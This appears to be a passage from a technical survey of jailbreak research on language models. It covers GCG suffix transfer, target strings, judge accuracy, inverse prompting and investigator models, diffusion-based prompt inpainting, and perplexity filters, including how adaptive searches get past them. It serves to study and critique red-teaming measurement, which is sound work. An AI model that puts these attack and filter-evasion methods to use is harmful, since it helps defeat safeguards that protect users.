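Suffixes can also transfer because similar models share a weakness to certain strings, even ones that neither model's users ever send. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open chatbots Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried several suffixes per request on the commercial models of 2023. The attack success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

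Transfer is more useful for checking whether a search has overfitted to its source models. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on other models rose during the first half of the optimization and then fell, while the score on the source models levelled off. The later token swaps were probably fitting quirks of the source models. A tester looking for failures that many models share might benefit from stopping early, although the suffixes would still be unlike anything in a chat log.

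### A target that researchers wrote

Zou and colleagues chose "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request as the target because they expected a model that began by agreeing to the specific request to go on to fulfill it. A complete harmful answer would be only one of many possible answers, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. "Sure" alone would require too little, because a suffix containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke could also make it likely.

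Still, the search maximizes the probability of one opening, whereas the probability of a harmful reply is a sum over all harmful replies, however they begin. A model can give a harmful answer without saying "Sure", and it can also recite the target and then produce nothing harmful. Using AdvBench's exact strings avoids arguments about whether the model complied, but it tests whether a suffix can make the model recite a text, not how the model would answer a user.

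*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of models following the target too literally. HarmBench, a later benchmark, mistakenly pairs a request for a romance scam script with a target string about a technical support scam. After GCG optimized a suffix for that target, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a tech support script, which the judge scored above 0.9 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. When asked for a ransom note, a version of Llama 2 repeated the target and continued directly with "a kidnappingless movie".

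Beyer and colleagues compared this affirmative target with an objective that has no target string at all. It maximizes the entropy of the reply's first token,

H = −Σ P(y₁ | r, s) · log P(y₁ | r, s)

where the sum runs over the tokens y₁ that could sensibly begin a reply, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. High entropy means that the model is very uncertain about how to begin. A model that almost always opens with a refusal then opens in many other ways, and some of those lead to a harmful answer. The table shows the ASR after 250 rounds of GCG with each objective, with one reply per request and with 50.

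| Target model | Affirmative, 1 reply | Entropy, 1 reply | Affirmative, 50 replies | Entropy, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With one reply, the affirmative target did better than the entropy objective on all four models. With 50 replies, each did better on two models, so suffixes can elicit harmful answers without being optimized for "Sure, here is". The entropy objective also produced replies whose first words were closer to those the same model uses for harmless requests, which makes the replies more typical of the model. But the suffixes still come from GCG, which does not push them to resemble anything a user would type.

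Part of the success needs no suffix either. When Beyer and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and sampled 50 replies to each, the ASR was already 46%. Comparing the affirmative target's 79% ASR at 50 replies with zero therefore overstates how much the search contributed. The 46% is probably the more relevant figure for casual rule-breakers, since the plain requests are much closer to what they send.

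### Successes that are false or degraded

The ASR counts every success equally, whatever the quality of the answer. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in using a list of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "illegal", and counted an attack as successful if none of them appeared in the reply. This test produces false positives, such as a reply that recites the target and then turns to gibberish, and false negatives, such as a detailed harmful answer that contains the word "illegal".

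A better judge reduces the problem but does not remove it. Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a language model trained to score harm, and had two people check 400 replies it had marked as harmful. The people agreed with 59% of the judge's positives when the test took a single reply per request, and with 54% when only one of many replies had passed.

With one reply per request, and ignoring harmful replies the judge missed, the share of requests with a genuine success is the reported ASR multiplied by the judge's precision. GCG's ASR on Llama 3.1 8B was 32% in this test, so a precision of 59% gives 19%. Beyer and colleagues' corrected table gives 25%, which would require a precision of nearly 80%, so the table and the precision seem inconsistent.

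At 50 replies their correction is much smaller, from 65% to 62%, because most successful requests have several flagged replies and only one has to be genuine. With five flagged replies and a precision of 54%, for instance, the chance that all five are false positives is about 2%. That calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. But if the judge accepts a script for the wrong scam once, it will probably accept the next one too, so the true ASR could be well below 62%.

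Searching for longer does not necessarily make the model's answers more harmful. The harm scores formed up to three clusters: refusals, replies that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As GCG ran, refusals became rarer, but on three of the four models the share of harmful answers among the non-refusals hardly changed. Beyer and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the affirmative target, which rewards agreement regardless of content. But a variant of GCG that rewards harmful content directly showed much the same pattern, and they could not explain why.

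Other studies have found that answers obtained by jailbreaks can be of little use. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Nikolić and colleagues found that the quality of such answers fell by up to 92%, with large differences between kinds of attack. Mei and colleagues found that many apparent successes were hallucinated and gave no information that anyone could act on. These findings cover jailbreaks in general, so readers cannot use them to lower every ASR for GCG or PRS by a set amount.

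A useless answer counts as a failure if the tester is measuring whether the model refuses, but it should not count if the tester is measuring whether the model gives real help with something dangerous. An ASR that mixes the two is hard to compare with another. For GCG on Llama-3-8B, Boreiko and colleagues report an ASR of 9%, Hu and colleagues 39%, and Lüdke and colleagues 70%. Boreiko and colleagues used different requests and a protective system prompt, but the other two groups used the same 100 requests and the same type of judge.

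A model that gives poor answers to optimized suffixes may still produce more harmful text when prompted in other ways. Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 recent models without any adversarial prompts. They asked the models to do routine-looking jobs that called for harmful examples, such as preparing test cases for a content classifier. Some of the texts contained highly specific instructions. A suffix search that returns only recitals and nonsense is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on tasks that look ordinary.

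## Inverse prompting: inferring a prompt from its response

A suffix search scores a prompt only by how probable it makes the target output. Inverse prompting also considers how probable the prompt was to begin with, and samples prompts that could plausibly have led to the response. The sampled prompts usually read like ordinary text, but whether they resemble what users send depends on which prompts the method initially treats as probable.

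### Bayes' rule for prompts

Bayes' rule, introduced above for harmful responses in general, also gives the probability that one particular response y came from the prompt x:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) · p(x) / P(y)

Here the deployment distribution p(x) is the prior over prompts and P(x | y) is the posterior. The target model supplies P(y | x), the likelihood. The denominator P(y) is the same for every prompt, so a method that only compares prompts can leave it out:

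P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) · p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A tester who could draw prompts from this posterior would have representative failures, because each prompt would turn up as often as it does among the real inputs that led to y. The sample still would not show how often y occurs. That is P(y), the term the method left out.

Outsiders don't know p(x), so they substitute another prior, π(x), usually the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt as text. This prior determines what counts as a natural prompt. Suppose a garbled string produces the response 90% of the time and an ordinary question does so 1% of the time. If π gives the question a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the string 10⁻⁸⁰, the question is about 10⁴⁸ times more probable under the posterior. The prior also affects how readable prompts rank against each other. If the response is a recipe for banana bread,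 a prior fitted to web pages favors the opening of a food blog, while a prior fitted to chat logs favors a short request.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, took 371 harmless trivia question-answer pairs and looked for a question that would lead to each answer, using a small Llama model they had fine-tuned on similar questions. GCG, which maximized P(y | x) alone, returned gibberish. Sampling from the posterior gave mostly readable questions. For "Roger Federer", one sample was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". It reads like a search-engine query, as do the questions in the fine-tuning data.

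Adding log π(x) to GCG's objective helped little when the search started from random tokens, but far more when it started from the output of a reverse model, which takes the answer and generates the question from its last token to its first. The posterior sampler also started from a reverse model's output. It proposed small edits, accepted only about 2% of them, and returned the final prompt. A language model judged the sampler's question the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers, but the rival methods in that comparison had started from random tokens, so some of the sampler's lead may come from its starting point.

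Language model inversion, a related line of work, tries to recover the actual prompt behind a response. *PTP* (2026) does this with a reverse model, then runs the reconstructed prompt through the original model to check that it gives a similar response. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used next-token probabilities from several steps of the response, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. Inversion results can be checked against the actual prompt, but the results of a backward search usually can't, because the target output comes from a tester's list and may never have had a real prompt.

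### Investigator models

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trained language models called investigators to write a prompt for a given target response. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and an investigator can then write prompts for new targets with little computation, whereas GCG starts a new search for every target. The investigator and the main target model were both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

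Training starts with ordinary supervised learning. Li and colleagues took prompts from a dataset (WildChat for the jailbreak experiments), had the target model answer them, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. If this training worked perfectly, the investigator would already match the posterior over prompts given an answer, assuming that the dataset is the prior and that the target model always picks its most probable token.

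Next comes direct preference optimization (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for each target response, and training makes it favor those that give the response a higher probability. The last stage repeats DPO in rounds, following a 1956 optimization method called Frank-Wolfe. From the second round on, the reward for a prompt is

log P(y | x) − λ · log p̄(x | y)

where p̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. A prompt that those investigators would readily write now earns less, which pushes the new round toward other strategies. The final investigator is a mixture of all the rounds.

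The three stages together are meant to maximize

E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ · E[−log p_θ(x | y)] + β₂ · E[log π(x)]

where p_θ is the investigator and the averages run over target responses and the prompts it writes for them. The first term rewards prompts that work. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which rewards variety. The third rewards fluency, with the target model's own probability for the prompt serving as π(x). The penalty λ in the Frank-Wolfe rounds equals β₁ − β₂.

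### When the objective gives the posterior

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the three terms combine into

E[log( P(y | x) · π(x) / p_θ(x | y) )]

The numerator is the posterior multiplied by P(y), which doesn't depend on the prompt. So the objective equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the investigator and the posterior. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when the investigator equals the posterior.

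With other coefficients, the best possible investigator is

p_θ(x | y) ∝ [ P(y | x) · π(x)^β₂ ]^(1/β₁)

In their main test on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which raises the likelihood to the power of about 1.7 and the prior to the power of one-sixth. If two prompts make the response equally likely but one is 10¹² times less probable as text, that prompt would be 10¹² times rarer under the posterior but only 100 times rarer under this objective. Li and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that investigators "emulate the posterior distribution over the prompts", but with these settings the target distribution is weighted much less toward natural text than the posterior is.

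DPO on its own corresponds to equal coefficients, β₁ = β₂ = β. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that training of this kind, which rewards a model while penalizing it for drifting from its original distribution, amounts to Bayesian inference with the original model as the prior. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the formula for the optimum. With log P(y | x) as the reward it becomes

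π(x) · P(y | x)^(1/β)

which is the posterior when β is 1. But Li and colleagues used the investigator from each DPO iteration as the prior for the next, and the jailbreak experiments ran 15 iterations per round. Even with β at 1, and supposing that every iteration reached its optimum, the likelihood would gain a power of 15. A prompt that works twice as often as an equally natural one would end up about 33,000 times as probable, when Bayes' rule makes it twice as probable.

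### The collapse into "repeat after me"

Li and colleagues first tested the investigators on 4,096 targets with known prompts. They took 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and had the target model continue each one. The investigator received only the continuation and had to write a passage that would lead to it. The table gives log-probabilities of the continuation, so higher is better. "Best" is the average score of the best among several attempts.

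| Training stage | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All Frank-Wolfe rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the prompts more effective but cut their variety by more than half. Many now simply contained the target. For "most inexhaustible source of magic", one investigator wrote "repeat after me" followed by the phrase. Later rounds penalized this, and the investigators used other strategies, such as opening with a table of facts or writing a passage that the target would naturally continue.

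The FineWeb passages show that this collapse moved away from the posterior. Each true passage is an exact draw from the posterior under a FineWeb prior, because Li and colleagues drew the passage first and then obtained the continuation from it. Very few web passages are requests to repeat a phrase. A classifier trained to distinguish the investigator's passages from the true ones would have measured the gap directly. Li and colleagues instead checked whether the investigator's passage made the continuation at least as probable as the true passage did, and a request to repeat the text does well on that check.

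For jailbreaks, the investigator wrote 25 prompts per target and submitted the one that made the target most probable. After DPO, it got Llama-3.1 8B to output 98.8% of the 574 harmful strings in AdvBench exactly and to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard set (another table in the paper gives 98% for that stage). After supervised training alone, it succeeded on 2.6% of the strings and 42% of the requests. So nearly all of the success on strings came from DPO, which pulls the investigator away from its WildChat prior. Still, the supervised investigator had trained on answers to mostly ordinary prompts, so it may have approximated the posterior poorly for such unusual targets.

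The example prompts that Li and colleagues print for the harmful strings all contain the string itself. This repetition may be close to what the posterior would give. If a model never threatens anyone unprompted, a particular threat may appear in its output mainly when somebody asks the model to repeat it.

Results were quite different for false beliefs. Li and colleagues took 3,600 misconceptions, such as the idea that red capes anger bulls, and searched for prompts whose answers would support them. Supervised training alone succeeded on 81.7% and the full procedure on 85.2%, again with 25 attempts each. One successful prompt asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, which a curious user might well ask. Another was a first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite. Llama's reply stayed within the story, which counted as support for the claim that vampire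 bites turn people into vampires.

### Swapping WildChat for UltraChat

WildChat contains jailbreaks that people wrote, which could help an investigator trained on it. To check, Li and colleagues repeated the supervised stage with UltraChat, a dataset of machine-written conversations. The new investigator still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama-3.1 8B. We therefore can't tell from an ASR of 100% whether the prior came from people or from a machine.

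Replacing WildChat with UltraChat did lower success on models that the investigator had not trained against. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of requests for which its prompts worked fell from 26% to zero. On GPT-4o, it fell from 28% to zero in one setup and from 16% to 8% in another. Perhaps the investigator had learned tricks that work on many models from the human jailbreaks in WildChat. But the datasets also differed in other ways, including size. The UltraChat version had about 1.05 million training pairs and the WildChat version had 110,163.

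Even the WildChat investigator started from a filtered subset of WildChat's traffic. Li and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, and only if it had between 128 and 1,024 characters, which excludes short questions and long pasted documents. Because a small number of users had sent many similar prompts, they also removed near-duplicates, which again makes widely copied jailbreaks look rarer than they are.

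### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

Most language models write from left to right, so they can't directly generate a prompt to go before a fixed response. A diffusion language model can, because it learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues used this ability to "inpaint" the prompt. They put 64 hidden tokens before the target response and had the model fill them in over 64 steps, restoring the response to its original wording after each step so that only the prompt could change.

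Such a model has learned the joint distribution of prompts and responses, q(x, y), and the posterior follows from it by division:

q(x | y) = q(x, y) / q(y)

If the model and the sampling were perfect, each prompt would appear in proportion to how often it comes before y in the training text, regardless of the target model.

In the main experiments, the program instead filled in the tokens the model was most confident about at each step. The prompts varied because the program hid a random part of the target response each time. Every prompt had the same number of tokens. Lüdke and colleagues report that random sampling at moderate temperatures worked about as well, but they measured attack success, and a sampler can succeed often while producing some kinds of prompt far too frequently.

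The training text matters. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models trained on 580 billion, 2.3 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. Their attack success rates against the version of Llama3-8B hardened with MixAT were 5%, 80% and 88%, respectively. The first model had also started training as a left-to-right model, which probably held it back. Diffusion models trained further as chat assistants did poorly, so all the main results come from models trained on general text.

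The prompts also look like general text. Of the three that Lüdke and colleagues print, one starts mid-sentence and continues like a news report, and another resembles a list of exam questions with answers. Users might paste such passages into a chatbot, but few would type them. The third asks for an alert about a blackmail email, although the original request was for the blackmail message itself. So inferring a prompt from a harmful response may produce one that suits a user with a harmless purpose, which adding a suffix to the harmful request can't do.

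Lüdke and colleagues found that the prompts had about the same perplexity as prompts from UltraChat and from Dolly, a set of instructions written by people. Neither is a log of chatbot traffic, and the lack of a comparison with real traffic seems normal for the field. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found only four published papers that use diffusion models to attack language models through text. They evaluate attacks by success rate, transfer, number of queries, perplexity and ability to evade defenses, but not by resemblance to user traffic.

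### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues, who used diffusion prompts to train safer models, proved a bound on the error from using a diffusion model in place of natural text. Suppose that every prompt-response pair has a loss between −M and M. Let L_nat be the average loss over harmful pairs as they occur in natural text, and L_diff the average when the responses stay the same but the prompts come from the diffusion model. Then

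|L_nat − L_diff| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, averaged over harmful responses. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no prompts in common. For a single response, the average of a quantity between −M and M differs between the two distributions by at most 2M times the total variation distance. Averaging over responses proves the result.

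The bound is useful only if ε is small, and Hu and colleagues assume a value for ε without measuring it. Two averages between −M and M cannot differ by more than 2M, so the bound is uninformative when ε is near 1. For scale, the classifier that told WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M with 78.7% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.57 between the two datasets. If the distance between a diffusion model and natural text were 0.57, the bound would allow an error of about 1.15M.

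A second gap opens up if the aim is to learn about users. Let δ be the average distance between the prompts that lead to harmful responses in deployment and those that precede the same responses in natural text. Distances of this kind add up at worst, so the error for users is at most

2M(ε + δ)

Training a diffusion model on more text should reduce ε, but it doesn't change δ, because δ depends on how chatbot users differ from people who write web pages. The bound also averages over harmful responses as they occur in natural text, but Hu and colleagues took the responses in their experiments from HarmBench, where each is the opening of a reply that agrees to the request.

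### Keeping the best samples

Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, ran them all on the target model, and kept the 16 whose answers a judge scored as most harmful. If no scores tie, the retained prompts follow the posterior restricted to its most effective 1.6%. Each prompt in that group becomes about 62 times as probable, and the probability of the rest drops to zero. The total variation distance from the original distribution is then 0.984, so the bound is 1.97M, barely below the 2M that holds for any two distributions. The bound may therefore be informative about the 1,000 samples, but it is nearly useless for the 16 in the training set. Ties would reduce the distance. If half of the prompts shared the top score and the 16 were chosen from them at random, it would be about 0.5.

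Li and colleagues' choice of the best of 25 prompts has a similar effect. Beirami and colleagues derived the distribution of the best of n samples for responses, and their formula works equally well for prompts. If π₁(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x once, and no single prompt is very common, the chance that x ends up as the best of n is roughly

n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · π₁(x)

where F(x) is the share of samples that score no higher than x. With 25 samples, the most effective prompt becomes 25 times as probable. A prompt of median effectiveness becomes about 670,000 times less probable. The total variation distance between the selected prompts and the original ones is about 0.84.

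Choosing the most effective prompts makes sense for training a safer model. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior, the model resisted diffusion attacks on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. They take this as evidence that training prompts must come from the region where natural attacks are likely. But both sets came from the same diffusion model, and they were ranked by how the target model responded, not by how natural the prompts were. The experiment therefore shows that effective prompts make better training data, but not that they are more typical of natural attacks.

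Selection is also hard to notice afterward, because each retained prompt is a genuine sample and may read as naturally as the discarded ones. A tester who wants to know how common a failure is among the sampled prompts should keep all 1,000 and report the share that caused it.

### A language model's prior and a user's prior

All of these methods produce readable prompts because π(x) favors readable text. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test whether such a prior also describes users. It measures the perplexity of several models on messages from WildChat users held out of the training data. The base version of Llama3-8B had a perplexity of 98.29, and the version trained as an assistant had 26.19. Training the base version on messages from other WildChat users lowered its perplexity to 5.60.

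Over a 70-token message, the difference between 26.19 and 5.60 is a factor of about 10⁴⁷ in probability. The base model may be closer to users than its 98.29 suggests, since a smaller Llama base model scored 37.68 and the larger one may just have handled the chat format badly. When the models also received a summary of what the user wanted, the assistant version scored 21.40 and the user-trained version 4.33, about the same ratio as before, so the gap isn't only a matter of topic. A language model's prior evidently misses much of how people word their requests.

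The choice of prior can change a measured failure rate considerably, even without a backward search. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o solve coding and math problems in conversation with a simulated user. It solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user but 57.4% when the model trained on WildChat users did, so the failure rate rose from about 25% to 43%. As the user, GPT-4o wrote clear, direct requests, while the user-trained model phrased the same tasks less helpfully. A prior that favors well-written prompts can therefore hide failures that ordinary users would run into.

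A tester could use a model trained on user messages as π(x) in any of these methods. Later auditing agents have a similar aim and use an explicit reward for realism. With the model from Naous and colleagues, the posterior would describe the English-speaking users of WildChat, who differ from most chatbot users in the ways described earlier. A company could train the same kind of model on its own traffic, but the company would still have to sample without favoring the most effective prompts, and it would need a separate estimate of P(y) to learn how often the failure happens.

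## What perplexity filters remove and what survives them

A perplexity filter rejects any input that is too improbable according to a language model. Companies can use one to defend a chatbot, and researchers use one to make a search return prompts closer to ordinary text. The first filters stopped nearly every optimized suffix, but only because the searches did not account for them.

### How a filter decides

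A perplexity filter uses a language model to give each token in a prompt a probability. This model can be the chatbot itself or a small separate model such as GPT-2. The simplest version computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if its perplexity is above a fixed threshold.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a prompt has 180 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 37. A windowed filter instead scores short stretches of the prompt, say ten tokens at a time, and rejects the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A window inside this suffix would score around 10,000.

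A filter's detection rate is the share of attack prompts it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts it rejects. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

### The first filters

Two groups proposed perplexity filters within about two months of GCG's release. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score 1,407 GCG prompts, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, and some had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short, whereas GCG always adds a long suffix to a complete request, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. They give no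 separate false-positive rate, only a score that combines false alarms with missed attacks.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested one perplexity filter on whole prompts and another on ten-token windows. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any harmful AdvBench request without a suffix, so that all of those requests would pass. Across five models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts got through. But the whole-prompt filter also rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%, which is too many for a filter that refuses every prompt it flags.

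The same study tried an early form of adaptive search, adding a term to GCG's objective that favored low perplexity. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack worked about as often as sending the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat. At the time, it seemed that a search could not produce suffixes that were both effective and fluent.

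NVIDIA offers a perplexity filter in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for controlling chatbots. According to the library's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*, the filter scores the beginning and end of longer prompts with GPT-2 Large. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary ones. NVIDIA had set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed that the filter would catch 49 of them.

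The library's second rule flags a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity is too high. This catches long, fluent prompts, which handwritten jailbreaks often are, so a chatbot that uses both rules rejects some long, predictable inputs as well as some strange ones. The second rule detected 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%.

### A filter built from pair counts

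Boreiko and colleagues wanted to compare attacks on different models under the same limits on fluency and computation. This is difficult with a neural scorer because perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so the fluency limit would vary with the target model. A neural score also doesn't show why a text was rated unlikely. They therefore measured fluency with a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it.

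Its probabilities come from their counts of adjacent pairs in a trillion tokens of text. If C(ab) is the number of times token b follows token a, and C(a) is the number of times a occurs, then

P(b | a) ≈ C(ab) / C(a)

with a small correction so that a pair the text never contained doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window w₁, …, w₈ contains seven adjacent pairs, and its perplexity is

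exp( −(1/7) · Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) ), with i running from 2 to 8

The filter rejects the prompt if any window scores above 38,276, a threshold that passes 99.9% of natural text. The same filter applies to every target model, and anyone can trace a high score to the pairs that caused it.

A threshold of 38,276 is permissive. If a scorer gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability, every text would have a perplexity of 32,000 and would pass. Averaging within each window also allows a few very strange pairs to pass. Suppose that a pair missing from the counts gets a probability of one in a billion and an ordinary pair one in a hundred. A window with two missing pairs then has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, while one with three has a perplexity of 100,000 and fails.

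### When the search takes the filter into account

Boreiko and colleagues tested the filter in two ways. In the static test, GCG and PRS ran as usual, and the filter then checked the prompts they found. In the adaptive test, the searches had to satisfy the filter while they ran. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten target models.

| Search | No filter | Static test | Adaptive test |
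|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 0.9% | 24% |
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |

GCG's static average is 0.009. The published table gives 0.09, which is the sum of the ten models' rates. The attack success rate hardly changed for attacks that already write fluent text. Boreiko and colleagues found that, even with the filter in place, searches over tokens did significantly better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt.

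When GCG had to avoid the rarest pairs in the adaptive test, it found other suffixes that worked almost as often. Suffix attacks are therefore not limited to gibberish that a simple check can remove, though the static test alone could give that impression.

These searches probably did better than the 2023 adaptive search because their constraint was easier. In the earlier test, lower perplexity always improved the combined score, so the search kept giving up effectiveness for fluency. In these searches, a prompt only had to stay below a generous perplexity limit. An ASR "with a perplexity filter" therefore means little unless the reader knows the scorer, the threshold and whether the search could adapt to the filter.

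### What the shift toward commoner pairs shows

In the adaptive test, the filter pushed the searches away from pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens and toward pairs that occur rarely. Boreiko and colleagues traced some of the rare pairs to particular sources, such as Reddit posts or computer code.

The adapted prompts typically passed the filter only narrowly, however, with a median bigram perplexity of 36,045 against a limit of 38,276. One would expect this if most of the strings that pass lie close to the limit, since lowering perplexity further does not help the search. An eight-token window with a perplexity of 36,045 is still about 10¹⁸ times less probable under the bigram model than one with a perplexity of 100.

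Llama-2-7B, a better language model, still gave the adapted prompts a perplexity of 56,338, more than ten times the limit of 5,000 that Boreiko and colleagues used for a filter based on that model. Adaptation had made the prompts acceptable under one scorer, which uses only neighboring tokens, but had not made them much more like ordinary language.

It also matters little that some of the pairs come from real Reddit posts, because the failure depends on the whole suffix. Users may well paste text containing one of those pairs, but the pair counts are not evidence that any user has sent the whole suffix.

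### Readable attacks

Some attacks pass perplexity filters without adapting to them because their prompts are already readable. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled about 1,040 prompts from each of four attack methods and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. This left 213 of GCG's prompts and 1,038 or 1,039 from each of the other three methods. One of the three was AutoDAN, which evolves and paraphrases whole prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for text planted in material that the model reads. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text.

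Jailbreaks written by people also pass perplexity filters. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, took 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and Discord, and tried them on six open-weight models with a windowed filter at five thresholds. The filter never rejected a prompt in 3,000 tests, and 346 of those tests (11.5%) ended in a successful jailbreak. With no defense, the average success rate was 13.3%. The filter can't have caused the difference because it rejected nothing, so the difference presumably reflects chance variation in the replies.

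So these filters mostly remove prompts that users rarely send and leave the jailbreaks that users copy from each other. Blocking a prompt x prevents its failures, which lowers the deployment failure rate R by p(x)·f(x). The strings in the earlier example turn up once in a hundred million inputs and work 10% of the time, so blocking all of them would cut the ASR from 93% to zero but lower R by only one in a billion. If casual rule-breakers with ordinary-looking prompts cause most failures, the filters would barely change R.

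Readable attack prompts still differ from ordinary ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods. They selected 1,012 benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of the three attacks designed for fluency. They compared detectors by the chance that a random attack prompt scores higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range over six scoring models.

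| Detector | Chance of ranking the attack higher |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Best windowed perplexity | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Accumulated change in uncertainty | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The first row's result follows from the matching, so it doesn't show that whole-prompt perplexity would fail on real traffic. The second shows that many of the suffixes still stood out within their own prompts. The third detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, compares this with its uncertainty on the developer's fixed instructions, and keeps a running total of the excess. On Llama-2-7B, adding up each token's surprise in the same way did even better, scoring 0.92 against 0.88, so the advantage seems to come from accumulating small deviations over many tokens.

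### More natural text can raise the measured failure rate

Requiring readable prompts can also raise or lower the failure rate that a study reports. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model produce at least 20,000 tokens, a failure that uses a lot of compute. An earlier method drew random numbers and converted them to tokens with a fixed random rule, which mostly gave strings of rare characters from several scripts. They replaced the rule with a diffusion language model that turns the random numbers into English text, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The table shows the estimated probability of the failure for four of the ten models they tested.

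| Target model | Random rule | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | 0.37% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked about 40 times less likely to fail than GPT-5.4 with the random rule, but almost equally likely with the diffusion model. GPT-OSS-20B went from one of the middle results with the random rule to one of the worst with the diffusion model. The assumption that gibberish always exaggerates a model's weaknesses is therefore wrong for two of these four models.

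The diffusion prompts were still easy to tell from what people write, with invented product names and sentences that broke off midway. Al-Lawati and colleagues set a perplexity filter using 735 prompts from the OpenAssistant project. When they allowed it to reject 1% of these human-written prompts, it caught every failure-causing prompt from the random rule and 67.9% of those from the diffusion model. When they allowed 5%, it caught 94.2% of the diffusion prompts.

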